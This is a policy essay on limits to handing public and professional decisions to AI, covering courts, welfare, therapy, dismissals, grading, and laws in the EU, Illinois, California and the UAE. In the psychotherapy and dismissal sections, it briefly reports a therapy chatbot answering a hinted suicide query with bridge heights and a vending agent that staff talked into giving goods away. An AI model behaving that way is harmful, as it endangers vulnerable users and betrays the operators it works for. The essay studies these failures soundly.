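Limits on contracting out inherently governmental functions are enforced more weakly than their wording suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* notes that even if a court declared a function inherently governmental under a constitutional test, the executive branch might still be able to contract it out. People also disagree about which functions should count. About 30,000 people sent a form letter asking for a broader definition, while about 240 sent a different one warning that the policy would discourage useful contracting.

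Some agencies have started to apply the doctrine to AI. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* describes a notice in which US Special Operations Command says it may use AI to summarise bids and point out their weaknesses. The command promises that its own personnel will make every final judgment and that it will not delegate decision-making authority to any AI tool.

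### Where AI differs from a contractor

The doctrine distinguishes federal employees from contractors, and a model running on an agency's own computers is neither. An official who approves its output is formally performing the function herself. A literal reading of the policy might therefore allow an agency to have a model write drafts that it could not hire a consulting firm to write.

Contractors also employ people whom an official can question. In *Abdicated Judgment*, Tillipman imagines an official choosing between bids for a federal contract. Short of staff and time, she adopts a 50-page AI report because she finds no obvious mistakes in it. When a losing bidder sues, she can repeat the ratings but can't explain them, and the AI supplier's licence may prevent her from finding out more. US administrative law expects decision-makers to have deliberated and to be able to give reasons, and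 procurement rules require their "independent judgment". Tillipman observes that AI can make the official record longer but less meaningful. She would allow the tools, but wants officials to be able to question, revise and reject what they produce.

The ideal AI judge would explain its ratings, so that part of her objection would no longer apply, but the requirement of independent judgment still would. A contractor's employees can also refuse an order, testify about it or go to prison for obeying it, none of which an AI system can do in any useful sense.

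In other respects, the comparison with contractors overstates the risks of AI. Governments distrust contractors partly because profit may influence their advice. That concern applies to a commercial AI model, but not to a system that the state built and owns. An agency can also test an AI system on thousands of old cases before using it, or rerun a case with only the person's race changed to see whether the result differs. The same rerun wouldn't work with a consultant, who would remember the first answer. Adding "or AI" to the contracting rules would therefore miss some dangers and forbid some harmless uses.

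### Lessons from administrative law

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares AI with government agencies instead. He asks a narrower question than those about courts or benefits, namely when people who govern AI, including companies that manage its risks, may delegate that work to AI systems. They face a difficulty similar to a legislature's when it delegates to an agency that knows more about its field and may pursue its own aims.

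He draws five lessons:

1. Overseers can trade some control for expertise. Too much interference wastes the agency's knowledge, and too little lets it choose its own goals.
2. Delegation should be specific and limited. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and some matters may be unsuitable for delegation altogether.
3. Procedure can partly make up for ignorance. A court that can't judge whether an agency was right can still check that it considered the evidence and gave its true reasons, not excuses it invented later.
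4. The people affected should take part, because they know things the agency doesn't and because participation makes the result more legitimate.
5. Relying on someone else's expertise is sometimes sensible.

Under these rules, an AI system might propose when a new model needs a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. The system might also allocate a company's limited safety-testing effort, but a person would have to approve large shifts.

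Caputo calls the analysis preliminary, and some of the borrowed rules are weak even for agencies. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking an intelligible principle in only one year, 1935. Having to give reasons disciplines officials partly because it takes effort, but a language model can produce 200 pages of reasons with almost none. A rule for AI would have to require somebody to verify the reasons. Caputo hopes that research into how models work will eventually reveal more about their reasons than anyone can learn about an official's.

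The lesson that some matters are unsuitable for delegation also needs more support. Caputo suggests that people should design critical risk thresholds and rules for military AI, or at least closely direct the AI that does, because of their consequences for human life. But importance alone isn't a reason to prefer people. Getting a threshold right matters more when more lives depend on it, and an ideal AI system would be better at that than people. The case for reserving such decisions for people has to rest on disagreement about how much risk to accept, or on the need for somebody who can refuse.

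### What people find acceptable

Supporters of reserved functions often appeal to public opinion. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 589 people in the United States for *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*. The sample matched the population by age, sex and politics. Each participant rated 12 of 100 ways of using or treating AI from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). They also marked whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability.

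| Use of AI | Acceptability | Called it risky | Saw a benefit | Called it unnatural | Saw less accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentences without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 50% | 62% |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 29% | 46% | 72% |
| Judge in small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 26% | 50% | 67% |
| Eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 51% | 20% | 60% |
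| Traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 56% | 25% | 52% |

All five fall below the neutral score of 4. Of the 100 uses, decisions about launching nuclear weapons scored lowest, at 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant scored highest, at 6.01. Only about 70 people rated each use, so small differences mean little. The wording also varied. The question on sentencing ruled out human review, while the one on benefits didn't mention it.

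The five qualities together predicted 91.4 percent of the variation in average acceptability, compared with 69.6 percent for risk and benefit alone. Part of the 91.4 percent may arise because people who dislike a use tick every bad quality. When Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this by giving equal weight to the views of people who accepted a use and people who didn't, the figure fell to 46.6 percent.

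The ratings suggest that much of the opposition might fade. Participants were about equally worried about accountability in sentencing and in benefits. In the study's statistical model for organisations, unnaturalness accounts for about 0.8 points of the difference in acceptability between these two uses, risk for about 0.7, and accountability for only about 0.02. A safer system would reduce the worry about risk, and familiarity might make the use feel less unnatural. People with more experience of a use tended to accept it more, although a single survey can't show whether experience changed their minds or they had approved all along.

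Public acceptance is some evidence of whether people will cooperate with an AI court, as any court needs them to, but it is poor evidence that the court has a right to rule on their cases. Majorities have accepted unjust institutions and resented courts that protected unpopular minorities, and few of the people rating asylum decisions will ever need asylum. If people do become more accepting of AI judges once they are in use, a government could also install one without consulting the public and cite favourable surveys five years later to justify it.

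Opinions deserve more weight when people form them after hearing the arguments. Eriksson and colleagues cite a deliberative poll by Arnesen and colleagues (2025), which found more support for using AI to place refugees and help welfare recipients into work than to make parole decisions. A legislature could commission such a poll before it votes on an AI court, and include former prisoners and refugees among the participants.

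## Drawing the line sector by sector

The reasons for keeping people in charge don't apply equally to everything a court or a school does. Sentencing a burglar and sending out hearing dates are both court work, but only the sentence condemns anybody. A legislature can separate such decisions with six questions:

1. Who is affected? The answer should include people outside the case, such as a claimant's children. If those affected are too young, ill or frightened to complain, the safeguards can't depend on complaints.
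2. Does the decision coerce anyone? If it takes away money, a home or liberty by force, a person should make it, unless whoever it binds can get a human decision first simply by objecting.
3. Can anyone reverse it in time? If not, a check has to come before the decision takes effect.
4. Are errors visible? If neither the person affected nor an auditor would notice a mistake, later audits protect nobody, and the system should act only after a person approves.
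5. Are values in dispute? If so, people should set the standard and rule on the cases it doesn't settle.
6. Is there an appeal to a person? It counts only if it is affordable, comes soon enough and goes to someone who can change the result. Without one, a person should approve the decision beforehand.

The strictest answer to any of these questions sets the limit on AI's role. Scoring the answers and adding them up would be worse, because a convenient appeal form could then outweigh an eviction. Better AI doesn't change the answers about coercion and disputed values, but an agency can change some of the other answers by changing its procedure. For example, if a benefits office keeps paying claimants until their appeals are over, a wrong decision to stop a benefit becomes much easier to undo.

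The questions apply to single decisions because the decisions within a sector vary too much for one rule. A single rule for health care would be too strict for appointment reminders or too lax for amputations. In *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning*, Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026) argue for the same approach in education and want researchers to ask who can start, veto or override each decision. They also point out that a pupil may seem to direct her own learning while software restricts what she can choose. A rule about a decision therefore has to cover the steps that determine its outcome, such as the assessment that a benefits official signs without time to redo it.

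The table gives short answers for five decisions, with a teacher's grading and guidance on separate rows because the answers differ.

| Decision | Who is affected | Coercive? | Reversible? | Errors visible? | Values in dispute? | Appeal to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-claims judgment | Both parties | Yes | Usually, by repayment | Poorly, if the debtor stays silent | In many contested cases | Yes, if she knows to ask |
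| Refusal of a benefit | Claimant and household | In effect, if she has no other income | Not after an eviction | The refusal is, but often not its cause | Sometimes | Yes, but often slow |
| Psychotherapy | Patient, sometimes family | Only in forced treatment | Not after a suicide | Rarely | Often | Only if a clinician is available |
| Dismissal | Employee and household | Yes, though by an employer and not the state | Seldom in practice | More to the employee than to the employer | Yes | Depends on the contract and country |
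| Essay grade | Pupil, and rivals for a place | Mildly | Until a university relies on it | If someone rereads the essay | Yes | Usually |
| Guidance to a pupil | Pupil | Rarely | Slowly | Often not for years | Yes | Yes, while a teacher knows her |

### A small-claims judgment

Estonia's often-cited robot judge never existed. In March 2019 *Wired* reported that the Ministry of Justice had asked Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, to design one for a backlog of small claims. The World Economic Forum repeated the story in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the ministry called the *Wired* article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had a project "or even an ambition" to develop one.

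Estonia does have a semi-automated procedure for money claims of up to €8,000. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026), creditors apply online and algorithms prepare payment orders, which creditors can enforce like judgments. Court staff still decide whether the court has jurisdiction and whether the debtor has properly received the papers. The procedure relies on fixed rules and a database and does not need a machine that can weigh evidence. For ordinary rulings, the chair of the Tallinn Administrative Court says that "courts do not use AI to draft decisions", according to ERR News's *Estonian court fines plaintiffs over false AI-generated claims*.

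Even this modest procedure ran into a problem that no test of the software would have revealed, since each order may have matched the creditor's application perfectly. A court has to check whether a consumer lender lent responsibly, but nobody submits evidence in a payment-order case. Judges therefore agreed to stop processing these claims for the time being, according to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. "We're just creating more debtors," said Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court. Payment-order cases fell by 34.3 percent in 2025, to 31,120, according to Luha's *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025*, and the halt may explain part of the fall.

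Latvia has gone further. The announcement by its parliament, the Saeima, *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (2026), says that since 1 July 2026 courts have been able to rule on simple debts of up to €15,000 without a judge assessing each case. The debtor has 30 days to object, up from 14. If she doesn't, the system generates a ruling within seven days and an electronic seal replaces the judge's signature, according to bb.lv's *За вашими долгами идут роботы* (2026). The article claims that neural networks now collect these debts, but the parliament describes only the automatic application of criteria set out in law.

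Latvia's procedure addresses the worry about coercion, because a debtor can leave it by objecting. But it treats silence as agreement, and a debtor may be silent because she never collected the letter. Latvian courts received more than 205,000 of these applications last year, about one for every nine residents. If 1 in 200 led to a wrong order, about 1,000 people a year would be ordered to pay money they don't owe. The court can correct an error on its own initiative, but only if it notices the error.

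Contested claims are harder, because someone has to decide whom to believe and often what was "reasonable". In "Judge AI" (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges did roughly the opposite. This counts in the model's favour only if sympathy has no place in the decision. In practice, AI still helps the parties rather than deciding cases. Andersen's *AI-tjänst bakom historisk domstolstvist* (2026) reports that Garfield, the AI law firm that English regulators authorised in 2025, has won its first court case, over an unpaid debt, with a human barrister arguing it.

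Under the test, software can issue orders for undisputed business debts if judges audit a sample. Orders for consumer loans require a check on the lender first. A judge should decide contested claims, and AI can prepare the file.

Delay is the best argument against keeping contested claims for judges. Substantive civil disputes in Harju took an average of 413 days in 2025, according to ERR News' *Case load rises, court delays worsen in Estonia in 2025*, and someone owed €2,000 might prefer an AI ruling tomorrow. If both parties agree to an AI ruling after the dispute has begun, there seems little reason for the state to stop them. The American Arbitration Association already offers an AI arbitrator for some construction disputes, though a human arbitrator reviews its awards. Agreement in advance should count for much less, since lenders would put it in the small print.

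### Refusing a welfare benefit

Benefits agencies mostly use AI to choose whom to investigate or to prepare decisions. Nevada, for example, agreed in 2024 to have a Google system draft rulings on unemployment appeals for officials to review.

Amsterdam made an unusually careful attempt to build a fair system for flagging welfare applications that needed investigation, as Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* reported in June 2025. The city consulted experts and claimants, found that its first model wrongly flagged too many migrants, and adjusted it. The city dropped the adjusted model after a live pilot in which it wrongly flagged too many Dutch citizens and women instead, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

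Results from poorer countries look different because the alternatives are worse. In Togo, the Novissi programme used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29 percent of rural people. Nowak (2026) reports in *AllotNet* that it missed 53 percent of those it should have reached, while the government's geographic methods would have missed 55 to 67 percent. A survey of household assets and living conditions could have reduced the figure to about 37 percent, but Togo lacked the necessary register. So the AI was probably the best method available.

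These studies cover how people are selected when budgets are tight or fraud is suspected. There is less evidence about ordinary refusals, in which a system reads an applicant's payslips and lease and applies the rules. Most of that evidence comes from simulations like the one for US food assistance.

Refusing a benefit claim can lead to eviction before an appeal succeeds, and the claimant may not be able to tell that the system misread a payslip. The test therefore requires an official to approve each refusal before it takes effect and to have enough time to read the file. The system could grant straightforward claims on its own, subject to later audits. Officials would also have to decide cases where the rule is vague, such as those that depend on whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple.

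Having a caseworker review the system's refusals protects claimants even if the system wrongly refuses fewer people than caseworkers do, because both must agree before anyone loses money. If the system wrongly refuses 100 people and the caseworker notices only 30 of those mistakes, 70 wrong refusals remain. Her review can't add any, because she can't turn a grant into a refusal. She may wrongly approve some claims, which costs money, and her review takes time. An office that keeps claimants waiting nine weeks for a review should pay them in the meantime.

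### Psychotherapy

Many people already use chatbots for psychological help. In a survey published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2025, about one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million users, that was over a million people a week.

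The best evidence for AI therapy is a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth researchers built for therapy. Michael Heinz and colleagues reported in *NEJM AI* (2025) on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 percent among participants with depression who used the chatbot, much more than among those on a waiting list. But researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial is weak evidence about unsupervised chatbots. It also didn't compare Therabot with a therapist.

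Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots for dangerous failures by giving them messages from imaginary patients. One patient had just lost his job and asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. A commercial therapy bot told him how tall the towers of the Brooklyn Bridge are. Human therapists responded appropriately much more often than the bots. Newer models may handle that message better, but a real patient can hint at suicide in ways that no test includes.

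Therapy involves several kinds of decision, and the test gives different results for them. AI can guide an adult through breathing exercises or mood tracking on its own if someone audits its conversations, because she can stop whenever she likes and mistakes rarely do lasting harm. A wrong judgement about suicide risk can do irreversible harm, so the system should bring in a clinician within minutes at even modest signs of risk. Diagnosis and changes of treatment also need a clinician. Forced hospitalisation coerces the patient, so it requires a person who will answer for the decision.

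Errors are unusually hard to see in therapy. A patient may enjoy a chatbot that agrees with her about everything and never learn that a therapist would have challenged her. Questions such as whether she should leave her husband also have no right answer that a model could be trained to find.

Critics of such limits point to the many people who will never see a therapist because they can't pay, live too far away or are ashamed to ask. Like the tenant without a lawyer, these people would otherwise get no help. The Therabot trial's comparison with a waiting list is therefore appropriate for them, though not for patients who already have a therapist. The lack of other help is a strong reason to allow supervised services that have done well in trials, and to be wary of a rule that removes those services while general chatbots remain available.

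### Dismissing an employee

Software has helped employers dismiss people for years. Documents that The Verge obtained in 2019 showed that an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 workers for low productivity in roughly a year. A system tracked their output and generated warnings and terminations, which supervisors could override. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human checks Uber made before cutting off several drivers were little more than symbolic.

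There is little evidence on how well AI chooses whom to dismiss, and it would be hard to get any from a trial because nobody can observe how a dismissed employee would have performed if she had stayed. The nearest test of an AI manager may be Anthropic's attempt to have its model Claude run an office vending machine, which Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) describe in *Regulating AI Agents*. In 2025 the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did much better at Anthropic, but the same system lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where staff talked it into giving away a PlayStation. An agent that staff can persuade in this way might also believe a malicious story about a colleague when deciding whom to dismiss.

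The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives a more ordinary example. A system reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A person opens her file and finds that she is on legally protected leave. The system's conclusion was wrong, even though its calculation was correct, because the timecards didn't record why she was away.

Under the test, a person should decide whether to dismiss an employee. A dismissed employee usually can't get her job back in time to matter, even if she wins in court, and colleagues may disagree about whether a slow worker who trains everyone else is a good one. AI may flag a problem and gather documents, but a manager should hear the employee's explanation and make the decision.

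A rule that limits only AI would hold it to a stricter standard than managers, who may be no fairer. Most American employees work "at will", which means that their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason that isn't illegal. Under such a rule, a manager could still dismiss someone immediately because he dislikes her laugh, while an employer who relies on AI and three years of performance data would have to produce more evidence. This inconsistency is a good argument for requiring every employer to have a fair reason, as many European countries do. Until a legislature does so, the limit on AI is still useful, because one bad setting can lead to dismissals in every warehouse, far beyond the staff of any one manager.

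### Grading and guidance

Teachers use AI to draft lessons, comments and marks, and some US states use it to score essays in public examinations. In 2025 Massachusetts had to correct about 1,400 essay scores after its contractor's AI system made errors. People had been rereading about one essay in ten, which would have included about 140 of the wrongly scored essays if the selection was random. Yet it was a primary school teacher in Lowell who raised the alarm, because the scores didn't fit the essays her pupils had written.

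AI graders often come close to human marks on average but misjudge particular essays. *Why teaching resists automation in an AI-inundated era* (Han, 2026) reports research in which AI graders undervalued good work that relied on reasonable inference and rewarded shallow answers with a tidy structure. Pupils who adapted to such grading would get higher marks while their writing got worse.

Trials of AI guidance have had more encouraging results, at least under supervision. Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi tested an AI maths tutor with 165 pupils in British secondary schools in 2025. Human tutors checked each message before sending it and approved about three-quarters with little or no editing. Pupils who had this help then solved about 66 percent of the first problems in a new topic, compared with 61 percent for those whom human tutors had helped alone. (Google makes the model,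 so an independent repetition would be welcome.)

Less careful designs can raise pupils' practice marks while harming their learning, so the harm may go unnoticed at first. In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school pupils. Those with an ordinary chatbot solved many more practice problems, but when they took an exam without it, they scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had never had it.

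Han rejects the idea of dividing teaching into separate decisions. Grading an essay shows the teacher what a pupil has misunderstood, which affects the next lesson and how the teacher words a criticism. If AI takes over the grading, the teacher loses some of the knowledge that made her guidance good. Han also argues that fully automating teaching would require fully understanding the human mind.

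The last claim would also count against human teachers, since none of them fully understands the mind either. The argument about lost knowledge is better, and the Lowell teacher supports it. But it is much weaker for final examinations. In England, examiners who know nothing about the pupils mark A-level papers, so this grading is already separate from guidance.

This suggests where to draw the line in grading. A machine can mark a spelling test or a multiple-choice paper if someone checks a sample. For final essays, it could be one of two markers, with a person resolving differences and rereading any essay on request. Teachers should still read ordinary class essays, even where AI drafts the comments, because reading them is part of teaching. An AI tutor can help with fractions under a teacher's supervision, but the teacher should judge whether a silent pupil is bored, lost or being hit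 at home.

### How four laws draw the line

The European Union and two American states have each chosen a different kind of limit.

| Law | What it forbids | What it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk list | Nothing merely because a use is on the list | Listed uses, if makers and users meet duties such as testing, record-keeping and oversight | Whether many general-purpose agents are high-risk |
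| Illinois's therapy law, 2025 | AI therapy without a licensed professional, and AI that talks to clients as a therapist | Administrative help and draft plans that a professional reviews | General chatbots that don't claim to offer therapy |
| California's care rule, SB 1120 | AI that denies, delays or changes care on grounds of medical necessity | Automatic approval, and help with preparing files | How much time a clinician must spend on a refusal |
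| California's dismissal law, SB 947 | Relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss | Relying mainly on one, if a person corroborates the result | What "primarily relies" means |

Annex III of the AI Act covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. It lists specific uses within each area, so the law is closer to a decision-by-decision approach than its headings suggest. The list includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, inform decisions to end employment, determine eligibility for public benefits, or help judges apply the law to facts. Psychotherapy isn't on the list, though therapeutic software may be high-risk as a medical device.

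A high-risk classification brings duties, including the human oversight required by Article 14, but no general right to a human decision. A recital, which explains the Act but isn't binding by itself, says that final judicial decisions must remain human. The duties have been delayed to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk, because the classification depends on intended use. An agent that its maker sells for general office work isn't obviously high-risk, but an employer who repurposes it to dismiss people may take on the maker's duties.

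The list also has gaps. It covers benefits systems used by public authorities or on their behalf, so a charity distributing its own aid may fall outside it, as Nowak points out. The Act defines AI partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, so a debt system like Latvia's may not count as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, even though its orders are just as binding.

Illinois comes closest to reserving a function for people. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars licensed professionals from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions or "detect emotions or mental states", and allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Read literally, the quoted words could stop a therapist from using a tool that searches session notes for signs of suicidal despair, which makes the law stricter than the test about supervised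 tools. The law is laxer than the test about unsupervised tools, because a teenager can discuss the same despair with a general chatbot as long as nobody markets it as therapy.

Under California's care rule, in force since January 2025, an insurer may refuse to pay for care as medically unnecessary only if a physician or another competent licensed professional makes that decision after considering the patient's history and the treating clinician's recommendation. That wording matters because a doctor can sign a refusal very quickly. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they refused through one automated system. That is too little time to consider a medical history, but the rule sets no minimum review time. It also can't be applied to many large employers that insure their own workers under federal law. A newer California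 law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. According to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), the person who corroborates a result can use the system's own data or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If she finds the result inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. Letting her rely on the system's data alone weakens the protection. In the timecard example, someone who checks only the timecards would confirm the absences and miss the protected leave.

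The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the system's output. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $500, which wouldn't trouble a large company, but the state can also order reinstatement.

The law is much narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). HR Dive reported that Newsom had objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. His objection was reasonable for scheduling software. But without contractors, the law doesn't cover many app-based drivers, who are among the people most likely to lose work because of an algorithm.

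### Permission in one direction

California's care rule is an example of one-sided permission, which lets AI make favourable decisions alone but leaves refusals or penalties to a person. An unnecessary scan usually costs the insurer some money, but a patient may die if a scan is wrongly refused, so it makes sense to treat the two errors differently.

The rule can also give reviewers more time. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a week and its clinicians have 1,000 hours to review them. Reviewing every request leaves 6 minutes for each, but if software approves 8,000, the clinicians have 30 minutes for each of the rest. They would know that the software had not approved any request they see, which may make them more likely to refuse. To counter this, the insurer could mix in some unmarked requests that the software would have approved.

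Nowak proposes a stricter version for humanitarian aid. AllotNet is a small model that ranks households and plans how to divide a budget among them. Under its governing rule, it "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own, and a person also judges the favourable cases. The model is meant to learn from choices that people in many cultures make about who should get help first, but so far it has learned only from an artificial population whose preferences Nowak fixed in advance. In that test, its planner achieved 99.4 percent of the benchmark result. This shows that the software can recover a known answer, but not whether it would treat real families well.

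The bigger difficulty is that when money is short, a household's place in the queue can determine whether it gets any help. Humanitarian appeals for 2025 received $12 billion of the $47.4 billion they requested. If an agency can afford to help 300 households, the 301st gets nothing, although neither the machine nor a person has rejected it. It may not receive a decision it could appeal.

A household's place in the queue also depends on how much it costs to help, because AllotNet's planner favours plans that meet the most need per dollar. Suppose two households would gain equally from $100 a month for three months, but one lives near a working market and can use cash, while the other needs food deliveries. The planner adds 8 percent for delivering cash and 35 percent for delivering food, plus $21 for administration in each case. Helping the first household therefore costs $345 and helping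 the second costs $426, so the second ranks lower because of where it lives. An aid agency might defend that choice, since the savings help others, but a person should make it openly. That person should also approve the cut-off and review the households just below it.

When the budget is fixed, automatic approval can also favor applicants with simple claims. An office might have 600 grants and 1,000 applicants. Software approves 500 simple claims on the first day and sends 500 complicated ones to officials, who find four weeks later that 400 of them are eligible. Only 100 grants remain. Every eligible applicant with a simple claim gets a grant, but only one in four eligible applicants with complicated claims does, although no one decided that simple claims deserve priority. The office could prevent this by holding back part of the budget until officials finish their review.

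A favourable decision can also hurt the person who receives it. In Utah's prescription pilot, wrongly renewing a drug is more dangerous than wrongly refusing to renew it. Yet the pilot's later phases resemble one-sided permission, because AI would renew drugs alone and send doubtful cases to a physician. In a benefits office, a mistaken grant can become a debt if the office asks for the money back two years later. A legislature could prevent this by barring the office from reclaiming money its own system wrongly approved, unless the claimant lied.

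Letting AI act alone only when its decision is favourable doesn't work in a dispute between two parties, because every ruling for the creditor is a ruling against the debtor. Release on bail is good for the defendant but may be terrible for his former wife. "Favourable" is therefore a poor basis for a statute. It would be better to let AI act alone only where a mistake would do little harm to anyone, including people outside the case, and where somebody would be likely to notice it.

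### Who should draw the line, and how often

Some decisions must be left to people because they coerce someone or depend on disputed values. Elected legislatures should decide which ones, since that choice is itself political. Regulators are better placed to set error limits and audit samples, which need technical knowledge and frequent changes. Professions should supply evidence about what goes wrong, but shouldn't make the final decision on whether their own work is reserved for them. Patients, claimants and pupils' parents also need a formal role, since they notice different failures than professionals do.

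The people affected can sometimes draw part of the line themselves. SB 947 exempts some workers if their union contract expressly waives the law and provides certain other protections. Such a waiver is reasonable where a union can bargain for something in return, but not for psychiatric patients or benefit claimants, who have nobody to bargain for them.

The EU has a useful model for revising the line. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to change the high-risk list, and gives it criteria for adding uses. These include how far people depend on the result, whether there is an imbalance of power and how easily someone can correct a mistake. The criteria cover most of the six questions, though not whether people disagree about values. But a yearly review can't make up for slow enforcement. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before chatbots were in common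 use, and the duties for listed uses will start more than six years later.

Limits that depend on performance need review at least once a year, and whenever the supplier changes the model or the office changes what it uses the model for. Limits based on coercion or values can last much longer. Each review should consider tightening limits as well as loosening them, because a regulator that asks only whether AI is ready for more authority may miss that it already has too much.

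Reviews also need someone who still sees the cases. Estonia's judges found out about irresponsible lending because the claims came through their courts. In Latvia, no judge needs to look at an uncontested debt, so a similar problem could go unnoticed for years. Reading a few hundred of those files each month, chosen at random, would take judges very little time compared with what automation saves them.

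## When acceptable steps add up, and whether they can be undone

A regulator who approves one transfer usually counts on a safeguard somewhere else in the system, and that safeguard may be the next thing to go. Suppose a benefits office wins four approvals over six years:

1. AI may assess claims, because an official signs every refusal.
2. AI may issue refusals without a signature, because claimants can appeal to a tribunal.
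3. AI may decide appeals, because auditors reread a sample of the files.
4. AI may carry out the audit, because a serious fault would show up in the appeals.

Each step removes the reason for approving the one before it, and by the fourth, the regulator is relying on appeals that AI already decides. Someone reviewing the applications one at a time might find all four fairly reasonable.

The appeals matter most to claimants. Suppose the office issues 10,000 refusals a year, 200 of them are wrong, and everyone wrongly refused appeals. If human tribunal members spot 80 percent of the errors, 40 remain. A tribunal that runs on the same model might spot only 10 percent, leaving 180, because the model misreads the fisherman's accounts the same way twice. That tribunal could still have passed its entry test by agreeing with experts on 98 percent of a random set of files, because few of those files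 would be the kind the model gets wrong, while all the appeals against wrong refusals are.

Staffing has the same problem. An office that lets most of its caseworkers go may plan to hire from the next town if the system fails, but the next town may have cut its own staff with the same plan. Reviewing each approval separately also wouldn't show how many officials in the whole country could still refuse an unlawful order, and the loss of those officials is the one emphasized in the gradual disempowerment argument. An easy precaution is to list in each approval the safeguards it relies on, and to reopen it when one of them disappears.

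### The United Arab Emirates' plan

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) set a total for how much government work to move to AI before making separate decisions about each use, while most governments reach a total by adding up such decisions. On 23 April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the systems are for "autonomous execution and decision-making", and the government expects lower costs and faster services.

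The Cabinet chose the services afterwards, approving a list for phase one on 18 May. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* gives four categories, which are services for citizens, services for residents, services for businesses, and general public services. These mostly describe who receives a service rather than what AI would decide. Two days later the government launched its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes them mostly as helping staff. Most of their work is informing and drafting. For example, the customer-service agent finds information for the employee who answers the customer.

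The UAE plans to train all 80,000 federal employees with support from nine technology companies, Ata reported in *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, told officials in May that the training would count towards promotions, appointments and performance reviews. He expects the trained staff to have the productive capacity of 800,000 employees, the state news agency WAM reported in *Al Gergawi* (2026).

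For those two years the government will judge ministers, directors general and whole agencies on how readily and quickly they adopt the technology and how well they master AI tools. In a post quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, Sheikh Mohammed also listed "quality of implementation". Each minister heads the team that makes the change in their ministry, and the team sets targets and indicators. A minister who suspended an agent because it was refusing valid applications would therefore hurt their own results.

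Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president and chairman of the Presidential Court, oversees the project, and Al Gergawi chairs the committee that runs it. They are also the most eager adopters. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* reports targets of 75 percent for the Presidential Court and for Al Gergawi's ministry. The Federal National Council, the country's closest equivalent to a parliament, can only advise.

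By late 2026 the UAE's federal government had mostly been preparing. The first phase built skills, surveyed existing services and set priorities, and the ministries' projects were to launch in the next, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). At the end of October, WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) took most of its examples of working services from individual emirates. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews some licences and medical appointments automatically, and in July Ajman announced that an AI agent had renewed a trade licence.

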